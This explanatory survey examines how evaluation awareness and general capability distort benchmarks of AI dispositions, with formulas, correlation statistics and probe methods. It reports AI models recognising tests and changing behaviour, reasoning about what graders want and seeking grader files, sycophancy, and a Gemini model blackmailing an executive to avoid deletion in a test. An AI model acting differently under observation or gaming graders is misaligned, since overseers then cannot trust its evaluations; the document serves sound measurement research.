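# Evaluation Awareness and Capability Correlation in Tests of AI Dispositions

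## How capability can enter a test of disposition

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare AI models. Most benchmarks measure capability, such as whether a model can solve a mathematics problem, recall a medical fact or repair code. Some AI safety benchmarks are meant to measure what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation when it could do several things. This tendency is called a disposition, or in many papers a "propensity". For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie, but safety researchers want to know how often it lies and under what pressure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the reason for measuring both: capability tests show what harm a system could do, but the likelihood of that harm depends on the system's propensity to use its capabilities.

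Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from dispositions mathematically. More capability always helps, so they write the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A disposition can be too strong or too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. This gives a hill-shaped curve, with success likely only while the model's tendency lies inside a band that suits the task. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model does worse on average by taking the long shot, and an over-cautious one by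 taking the sure $10. But a model may also choose badly because it cannot multiply a payoff by its probability, in which case the item measures arithmetic rather than attitude to risk.

Capability can also distort a test of disposition because a capable model may notice that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In an early anecdote from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone had perhaps inserted a passage as a joke, or to check whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from deployment, and distinguishes this capability from a model's propensity to wonder unprompted whether it is being evaluated and act on the conclusion.

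### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Two items on the same moral theme can measure different things. This invented item is closer to a test of knowledge, because the model only has to identify the wrong act: "Ana finds a wallet on the bus. She keeps the cash and throws away the cards. Is this wrong?" In a second invented item, the model has to choose what to do: "You are a merchant in a text adventure, and you win by holding the most gold at nightfall. Your rival has left his strongbox open. Do you take the gold or carry on selling?" A model that answers the first item correctly may still take the gold in the second.

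A disposition-like item can be an ordinary message from a user, such as "I'm certain you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. I'm right, aren't I?" The model may well answer correctly when the same question is worded neutrally, and the item measures whether it drops that answer to please the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this tendency, sycophancy, as flattering or validating users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information.

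*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability. Scores on ETHICS, a benchmark in which models judge everyday moral situations, correlated closely with capability. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based choose-your-own-adventure games, and on a sycophancy test did not rise with capability. Ren and colleagues proposed that ETHICS measures moral knowledge and the other two measure propensities. But they warned strongly that a test of propensity can still measure capability, and that only the data can show whether it does.

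The merchant item shows why the warning is justified. Suppose the author removes the game and rewrites the item as "Would you take the gold?" The question is still about the model's own conduct, but the model can now answer by describing what a decent merchant does, which is the skill that the wallet question tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related complaint about personality-style "what would you do" questions, in which the answer has no consequences.

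### Three routes from capability to the score

The route that has drawn the most attention is the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Test items often have features that are rare in ordinary use, such as a neatly structured dilemma or a fictional company whose inbox contains a single compromising email. A model with better reading comprehension notices more of these cues, but this changes its score only if it also behaves differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a report on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes both conditions in its account of the threat to validity, which is that models must "recognise and act on" being in an evaluation. The essay *A framework for eval awareness* uses the term "evaluation gaming" for acting on this recognition strategically.

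*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of detection, behaviour change and internal representation across 37 models with publicly downloadable weights. Only one of the fifteen correlations between the measures was significant, and it linked better detection to weaker resistance to the way a request was framed. A test builder therefore cannot infer the size of a behavioural shift from a recognition rate, or assume that the two are unrelated.

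Capability can also help a model guess the wanted answer, meaning the response that the item's author scores as good, even when the model doesn't suspect a test. A model that has read a great deal of moral advice can tell which choice an onlooker would approve of in the strongbox scene just as well when it believes that a real player is typing. A model may also be sure that it faces a test without knowing what the author hopes to see. *A framework for eval awareness* treats knowing that an evaluation is under way and knowing its purpose as separate matters. Sometimes a model knows both. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that reason about "what the grader wants" and search the test environment for files with names like "grader.py".

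If a model guesses the approved answer in a test, the score still predicts its conduct correctly as long as the model also works out the approved answer in use and acts on it. Test items damage the benchmark when they make the wanted answer much more obvious than real situations do, or let the model give it without giving anything up. A strong model then earns marks for inferring what the test's author wants, in a situation that its users will never put it in.

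The remaining route is instruction-following. A disposition item usually gives several instructions, such as to play a role, remember what the character is carrying, and reply with a single letter. A weak model may fail to follow them and produce unusable output. If the scoring rule counts unusable output as a failure, weak models look less safe than they are. If the rule counts only harmful acts, the same output makes them look harmless, and the capability correlation (the rank correlation, across models, between the benchmark's score and a general capability score) can change sign. Following instructions well can also make a model look either more or less safe. For example, the model that best follows an instruction to finish with the most gold has the strongest reason to rob the strongbox.

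This problem is older than the concern that models recognize tests. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) addressed it in tests of ability by comparing formats in which the model must produce an answer with less demanding ones in which it chooses from a list. To reduce the problem in disposition tests, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their items easy. Each item has two options that attract models with opposite biases and a third that is irrelevant or plainly inferior, so a model that answers at random does worse.

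### A simple model of the score

The effect of recognition on a score fits into one line of arithmetic. Take a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, where higher means safer. Let d be the score a model would get on these items if it did not recognise the test. Let r be the probability that it does recognise it, and e the shift in its score when it does. On a share r of occasions the model scores d + e, and on the remaining 1 − r it scores d. The average is (1 − r)d + r(d + e), which simplifies to:

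**score = d + r × e**

The table applies the formula to two invented examples. No real model supplied the numbers.

| Invented example | Model | d | r | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: same disposition | Weaker | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| | Stronger | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2: stronger model worse | Weaker | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| | Stronger | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

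In example 1, the two models behave identically when they do not recognise the test. The stronger model's lead of (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.20 = 0.14 comes entirely from recognising the test more often. Anyone who treats the scores as measures of disposition will report an improvement in safety that has not happened.

Example 2 is the more worrying of the two because nothing in the scores looks odd. The stronger model's unaware score has fallen to 0.46, but its greater skill at spotting tests makes up exactly the difference, so both models score 0.62. A builder who checks such a benchmark against capability finds no correlation and may conclude that the benchmark is sound. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good.

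Both examples assume that recognition improves behaviour, but it need not. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines Gemini in three test environments, including one in which a fictional AI can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. Gemini took fewer unethical actions when its reasoning described the scene as a trap or a safety evaluation, and more when it described the scene as a puzzle or role-play. The researchers stress that this is an association and that they have no direct causal evidence. If it reflects a causal effect, e can be negative. With e = −0.20 and the other numbers of example 1 unchanged, the scores become 0.58 and 0.44, and the stronger model looks more dangerous only because it recognised the test more often.

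Therefore, e is an average over whatever the model takes the test to be for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they provoked the most talk of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its limits. The quantity e compares the same model on the same items, with and without recognition. These gaps don't estimate e, because the model suspected a test more often on some prompts than on others, and it may have been readier to refuse those prompts anyway.

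The score without recognition, d, is not a pure measure of disposition either, because a model that recognises nothing can still guess the wanted answer or fumble the format, and both affect d. Models may also have less of a stable trait than the word "disposition" suggests. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a study of 56 models, attributes most of their apparent personality on questionnaires to the way they respond to the format, and raises the possibility that language models lack human-like dispositions altogether. It is safer for a benchmark builder to read d as a rate of behaviour on these items under these conditions.

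### Mediator, not confounder

It is tempting to call evaluation awareness a confounder of the relation between capability and score. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them move together even when neither affects the other. Recognition does not make a model capable. It is one of the things that capability makes possible, and it then affects the score, so it lies on the causal path between them:

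capability → recognition → changed behaviour → score

A variable in that position is a mediator. In example 1, the link between capability and score is real, since the stronger model scores higher because of something it can do. Recognition instead confounds the interpretation of the score as a measure of disposition. Adjusting for recognition therefore splits capability's effect into a part that passes through r × e and a remainder, but does not show that the original correlation was spurious.

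Real training complicates the diagram. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised detection more than model size did. This stage of training may well also change how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. If so, training is a common cause of r and d, and comparing models with different training histories will mix the two.

### Is conduct under test a disposition too?

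There is a reasonable case for not adjusting the score. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in some kind of situation, and a test is one kind of situation. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is checking, that is useful to know for an operator who intends to keep checking. Bad behavior in a test can also be informative. Google DeepMind's researchers do not excuse Gemini on the grounds that it thought it was solving a puzzle, since a model that so readily treats a task as a puzzle may do the same in deployment when a real problem looks like one.

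Few readers take a safety score as a measure only of behaviour under observation, though a benchmark that claims no more than that has nothing to correct. Developers use such scores to decide whether to release a model, and Nayan and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks rest on the assumption that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in deployment. Testers have sometimes had to abandon that assumption. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found so much stated awareness of testing in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

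A model in real use may also suspect a test now and then, so its score there would be d + r(use) × e. If d and e are the same in both settings, the benchmark misstates the model's conduct in use by (r(test) − r(use)) × e. This error is zero if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, even if it is very suspicious, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior. However, the assumption that d is the same in both settings is demanding. *A framework for eval awareness* describes a hypothetical model that passes a realistic test in which it builds a company's security systems alone, believing throughout that the work is real. The model then performs badly in deployment because the actual job is done in a team.

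## Computing a benchmark's correlation with capability

The builder of a disposition benchmark needs to know whether its scores correlate with capability before asking how capability affects them. Ren and colleagues proposed a way to check this in 2024. They were worried about "safetywashing", the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, which is easy to do when a bigger model scores better on a safety benchmark without anyone having worked on its safety. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have run similar checks on newer models, often with other measures of capability.

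### From a table of scores to one correlation

The check starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. The twelve benchmarks included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short passages). They ran a separate analysis on 27 base models, which have not been fine-tuned this way.

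A score of 60% can be poor on one benchmark and excellent on another, so raw scores are not comparable across columns. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries and dividing by the column's standard deviation puts them on a common scale. An entry of 1.5 then means that the model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that benchmark.

Principal component analysis turns the twelve standardised scores into a single number. It finds the weights, one per benchmark, for which the weighted sum of the scores varies most from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit). This sum is the first principal component. If zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then:

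**capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂**

Scores on capability benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, so the weights usually share a sign and the result behaves much like an average. Software sometimes makes all the weights negative, and the builder must then flip the sign or every later correlation will be reversed. The chat models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. These scores are relative, so adding or dropping a few models changes all of them.

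One number is a fair summary of capability only if the benchmarks largely agree. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later found a similar result when it applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance.

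The last step brings in the safety benchmark. Its score has to point the right way, with higher meaning safer, so a rate of successful attacks becomes a rate of failed ones. The capability correlation is then Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores. With n models and no ties, and with g as the gap between a model's capability rank and its safety rank, the formula is:

**ρ = 1 − 6Σg² / (n(n² − 1))**

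Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one, so the sum of squared differences, Σg², is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

Using ranks keeps a single extreme model from distorting the result, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. If five models, in order of capability, scored 0.601, 0.602, 0.603, 0.604 and 0.605, the correlation would be perfect even though the differences are too small for any user to notice. It therefore helps to plot the scores as well. Ren and colleagues did this and found that scores on MACHIAVELLI, the set of text adventures, changed little from model to model.

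They also repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, so that the result would not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens where no published figure existed, and had values for 21 of the 26 chat models. The correlation was nearly the same as before for ETHICS (81.6%) and exactly the same for sycophancy (−66.8%).

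### Reading the figures for ethics and bias

The table gives the results for ethics and bias. Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means 0.822. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives a rough 95% interval for the chat figure, calculated from the number of models using a formula explained in the next subsection.

| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models | Rough 95% interval, chat |
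|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 70.3% | 64% to 92% |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −48.3% | −74% to −14% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% | −84% to −38% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% | 30.8% | −66% to 2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8% | 83.6% | 54% to 89% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −31.6% | −12% to 61% |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 14.1% | −6% to 64% |

The lower four rows cover tests of social bias. BBQ consists of short questions about people from different groups, and the text settles the answer in the disambiguated half but not in the ambiguous half. CrowS-Pairs measures stereotyped associations along lines such as race, religion and age. Discrim-Eval compares a model's decisions about people from different groups, such as who should get a loan or an organ transplant.

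Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether such a figure is large. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average in their chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a similar, more recent figure from Ilić and Gignac, who analyzed 591 models on twelve tests and found a mean correlation between tests of 0.73. ETHICS therefore correlates more strongly with the capability score than capability benchmarks typically do with one another, although the correlations for its parts range from 38.8% for the items on duties to 75.0% for those on utilitarian comparisons.

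In the 2024 paper, a correlation below 40% counts as low. This cut-off is a convention, and the label "low" can mislead when the correlation is negative. Higher scores on the sycophancy benchmark mean safer behaviour, so its correlation of −66.8% means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Safetywashing is not a concern for this benchmark, because training a bigger model will not improve the score on it. But for measuring a disposition separately from capability, the size of the correlation matters regardless of its sign. The sycophancy ranking follows the capability score in reverse, about as closely as one capability benchmark typically follows another.

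The top rows of the table fit the distinction between moral knowledge and propensity, but Ren and colleagues warned against relying on that distinction without data, and their other results support the warning. TruthfulQA is meant to measure a model's tendency to repeat common misconceptions, which sounds like a disposition, yet its multiple-choice version correlated with capability at 81.2%. The correlation was 32.8% when chat models wrote their own answers and a judge model marked them only for truth, and 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A builder who relied on the benchmark's description, or who tested one scoring rule and assumed the others behave alike, would have missed this.

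### How much 26 models can show

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise, and 26 models is a small sample. The usual way to estimate the imprecision is Fisher's transformation, which converts ρ into a quantity z whose error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models:

**z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)**

Take a correlation of 0.3, close to the figures for CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval, with n = 26.

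1. z = ½ ln(1.3/0.7) = 0.310.
2. The standard error is 1/√23 = 0.209.
3. The 95% range for z is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.209, which runs from −0.099 to 0.718.
4. Converting both ends back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives −0.10 to 0.62.

A benchmark with a "low" correlation of 0.3 might therefore be unrelated to capability, or almost as strongly related to it as two capability benchmarks are to each other.

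This calculation is approximate and understates the uncertainty. Fisher derived the formula for ordinary correlations between normally distributed quantities. For ranks, statisticians often increase the standard error by about 3%, which barely changes the interval. The larger problem is that the formula assumes the models are independent. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and three to Llama 2, and members of a family share training data and methods. If the 26 models provided only as much information as 13 unrelated ones, the interval would run from −0.30 to 0.73.

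By the same formula, a builder needs about 44 independent models to distinguish an observed correlation of 0.3 from zero, and about 82 to distinguish an observed correlation of 0.2 from the cut-off of 0.4.

Correlations computed on a small panel of models can be badly misleading, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) on several safety benchmarks. One was R-Judge, in which the model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. On their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with MMLU at 0.85, but with twenty models the correlation was only 0.16. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven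 from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Results on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the widest recent survey, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and grouped the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks in the groups for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. They report that their findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

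For some groups, this threshold is low. Bias benchmarks often correlated with one another at around zero, so a modest correlation with capability was enough to exceed it. The ethics result is firmer because a second analysis, of individual answers, supports it. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them using either one shared ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. When they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was the same for pairs of capability benchmarks. It was 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, which reward models for turning down harmful requests and for accepting harmless ones, respectively, so the method can detect a difference when one exists.

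They also tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabelled. Ignoring signs, they subtracted a benchmark's average correlation with its own group from its average correlation with a rival group. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning group than with the bias group, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This accuracy score averages the ambiguous and disambiguated halves, which had opposite signs in the 2024 chat models. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. They computed their intervals by resampling whole model families instead of single models, which deals with the dependence that Fisher's formula ignores. Anyone building a new benchmark can use this method, and can also run the benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results with the scores Desai and colleagues published.

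There is less evidence on what models do when they could act badly, and the correlations are mostly weak. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much safer. However, LMArena ratings are a noisy measure of capability, and noise tends to pull correlations towards zero. Ren and colleagues, who treated the site as an alignment benchmark, found that it correlated with their capability score at 62.1%. For agents that operate phones, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.239 between general capability and a safety measure called Cond-Safe. That figure comes from only eight models, and Fisher's formula gives it a 95% confidence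 interval of about −0.56 to 0.81.

Wang and colleagues combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to measure capability, and correlated it with how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse, much as on MACHIAVELLI. It weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newly tested models, for a total of 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, strengthened from 0.08 to 0.34. The interval for each change included zero, so it is unclear whether the added models really differ from the original ones, but the results do show that the −0.44 was too uncertain to rely on.

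Later work has only partly rechecked sycophancy, which had the strongest negative correlation in the table. The unsafe-behaviour group in the survey by Desai and colleagues includes a sycophancy test, and the group as a whole correlated strongly and negatively with capability. But the group also includes WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which a capable model looks dangerous simply because it knows more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy against release date instead. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but among models released since 2024 the upward trend was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Release date is a crude stand-in for capability, since developers often release small models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the steep relation of 2024 holds today.

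Several of these studies show that seemingly minor choices can greatly change the correlation. Using the same models and answers, Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.76 with the benchmark's headline metric and 0.16 when they counted only correct verdicts on harmless records.

Question format can also affect the correlation. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than measuring the same concept did. A multiple-choice test of disposition may correlate with MMLU partly because both are multiple-choice, so its builder should compare it with capability benchmarks in more than one format before drawing conclusions.

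Pooling can also create a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, giving 100 model-language pairs. Across these pairs, accuracy on a multilingual MMLU correlated with attack success rate at −0.47 and with cultural sensitivity at 0.84. Subtracting each model's and each language's average shrank the correlations to −0.03 and 0.23. Most of the apparent link came from average differences between models and between languages, and the 100 pairs were far from equivalent to 100 independent models.

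Averaging several safety benchmarks and correlating the average with capability would also be a mistake, because a weak or opposite correlation in one component could mask a strong one in another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, compared with the 70% or more typical of capability benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

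### What the correlation leaves open

Even a precise correlation does not show how capability affects the score, since any of the three routes, or a real difference in disposition, can produce the same coefficient. For example, the sycophancy figure is almost identical in base and chat models, so fine-tuning for conversation cannot fully explain it. At least two explanations remain: larger models may be more inclined to please, or they may be better at working out which answer the user would like to hear.

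The correlation can also be negative when more capable models don't behave worse. In one part of the DecodingTrust benchmark, the model uses a person's age, education, race, gender and other attributes to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. It loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that scores fell as performance on knowledge benchmarks rose. They suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality may reproduce it in its predictions.

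A correlation near zero is no easier to interpret, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did for the two invented models that both scored 0.62. Fine-tuning may shift the balance between such effects. The correlations for CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous half of BBQ changed sign between base and chat models, though all four intervals include zero and chance could explain much of the change. The desired answer on BBQ's ambiguous items is also fairly easy to guess, so capability can affect scores that way too. Separating these effects requires further measurements on the same models.

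The age of the 2024 figures also limits their use. All 26 chat models date from before the middle of that year, and so predate most of the evidence that models recognise tests. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis, mostly because they were technically difficult to score. If none of the 26 models recognised the tests, r was close to zero for all of them, and the term r × e had almost no effect on their scores or the correlations. Current models may differ widely in r, so the low figures for CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval don't show how those benchmarks behave now. A builder who wants to rely on these benchmarks would need to run them again on current models and record how often each model recognises the test.

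## Measuring whether models recognise the test

Researchers infer whether a model has recognised a test by asking the model, reading what it writes while it works, or examining its internal activity as it processes the prompt. These methods can give different results for the same model, and none directly measures r, the probability that a model recognises a particular benchmark while taking it.

### Asking the model

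The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on nine frontier models in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model rates two test transcripts at 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones at 0.6 and 0.2. It rates the test transcript higher in three of the four possible test-real pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

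The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83. Human judges scored about 0.92, which *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes as a human upper bound. Tests of agents were easier to recognise, with a best AUROC of 0.95, according to Li and colleagues, who built EvalDetectBench on the same design.

For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions about where a transcript came from, four of them from a study by Needham and colleagues. One question was whether someone would use the output or whether it was "being scored or judged by evaluators". For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the model gives the "test" answer. Using one fixed set for every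 model lowered AUROC by as much as 0.08. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the bottom of this range, well below its 0.83 in the Needham study, so AUROCs from different transcript collections are not comparable.

Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on recognition, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that the questions bring out its full ability. The question itself may also suggest that the transcript is a test. If that raises every transcript's score equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may raise some scores more than others.

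The average share of "test" answers is not a reliable estimate of r. Three frontier models averaged above 0.83 on a subset of the benchmarks in EvalDetectBench, but in a separate experiment with two questions, six models also averaged about 0.5 on real coding sessions. A model that answers "test" this often when asked will not necessarily suspect a test as often while working.

The real transcripts can also introduce bias. In the same experiment, models from all three developers rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. If the test transcripts come from one model and the real ones from another, the AUROC partly reflects differences in writing style. Li and colleagues recommend taking real transcripts from the same model family as the model under study.

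### Counting what the model writes about testing

A second model can instead search the reasoning and answers from a test for places where the tested model says it is being tested. Such statements are called verbalised awareness. This method needs no leading question and measures recognition while the model is doing the task. Apollo Research used it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs on its tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals).

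Counting how often a model mentions being tested normally gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing about it. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention testing less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and sampled three answers to each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically) and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. Olmo3-32B had the most answers above 0, at 6.10%, but nearly all of these were rated "weak or ambiguous". Only 0.13% of its answers showed explicit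 awareness or strategic adaptation. Benchmark builders who report a rate of verbalised awareness should therefore state their threshold. With a looser threshold, the count may include remarks that do not reflect recognition, and it is then no longer a safe lower bound.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen so that the sum separates two kinds of text. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can generally use it only on open-weight models.

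Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:". The method has three steps:

1. Run both prompts of each pair through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, in one layer.
2. Subtract the real-use activations from the test activations in each pair, and average the differences over all the pairs. This gives a direction, v.
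3. Divide v by its length. The score of any new prompt is the sum of its activations multiplied by the corresponding entries of this scaled direction.

With aᵢ(test) and aᵢ(real) as the activations for pair i, n as the number of pairs and a(x) as the activations for a new prompt x, the formulas are:

**v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ(test) − aᵢ(real))**

**probe score of x = a(x) · v / ‖v‖**

Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign of the score.

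Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the test prompts in two pairs give activations of (5, 6) and (4, 7), and the matching real-use prompts give (1, 3) and (2, 2). Subtracting the real-use activations from the test activations gives (4, 3) and (2, 5), which average to (3, 4). This average has length 5, so the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (4, 5) then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and one with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, so the probe ranks the first as more test-like.

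Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their pairs kept the question the same and changed the answer. For example, one version answered yes to "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and the other answered no. They built a probe for each of the model's 80 layers and tested the probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), some from tests and some from real use. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. These comparisons make it unlikely that the probe measured only length or punctuation. The 0.816 is somewhat inflated, however, because they used the same prompts to choose the layer and report the result.

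A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates tests from real use, but not that the model uses this information, or that the information is about testing rather than something that usually accompanies testing. A probe can also miss this information if the model does not represent it along a single direction.

### Does recognition rise with capability?

Recognition is most likely to affect a benchmark's capability correlation when r differs systematically between weaker and stronger models. Several results suggest that it does. In EvalDetectBench, the newest model in each closed family had the highest AUROC. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Frontier models also did better than smaller open ones on the chat transcripts from the study by Needham and colleagues. In that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet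 scored 0.789 and GPT-4.1 0.760, while the best of the 37 open models that Nayan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714. Humans scored 0.819 on these chats and 0.92 on the full collection.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. They applied the probe method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They report that their measure of awareness follows a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of model size, and they propose using this law to forecast the awareness of larger models.

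There are reasons to doubt that forecast. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, from the main analysis because they suspected benchmark contamination. Their measure is the distance of AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that reliably ranks prompts backwards also counts as evidence of awareness. They also used each model's best layer, which may favour larger models because these usually have more layers to choose from.

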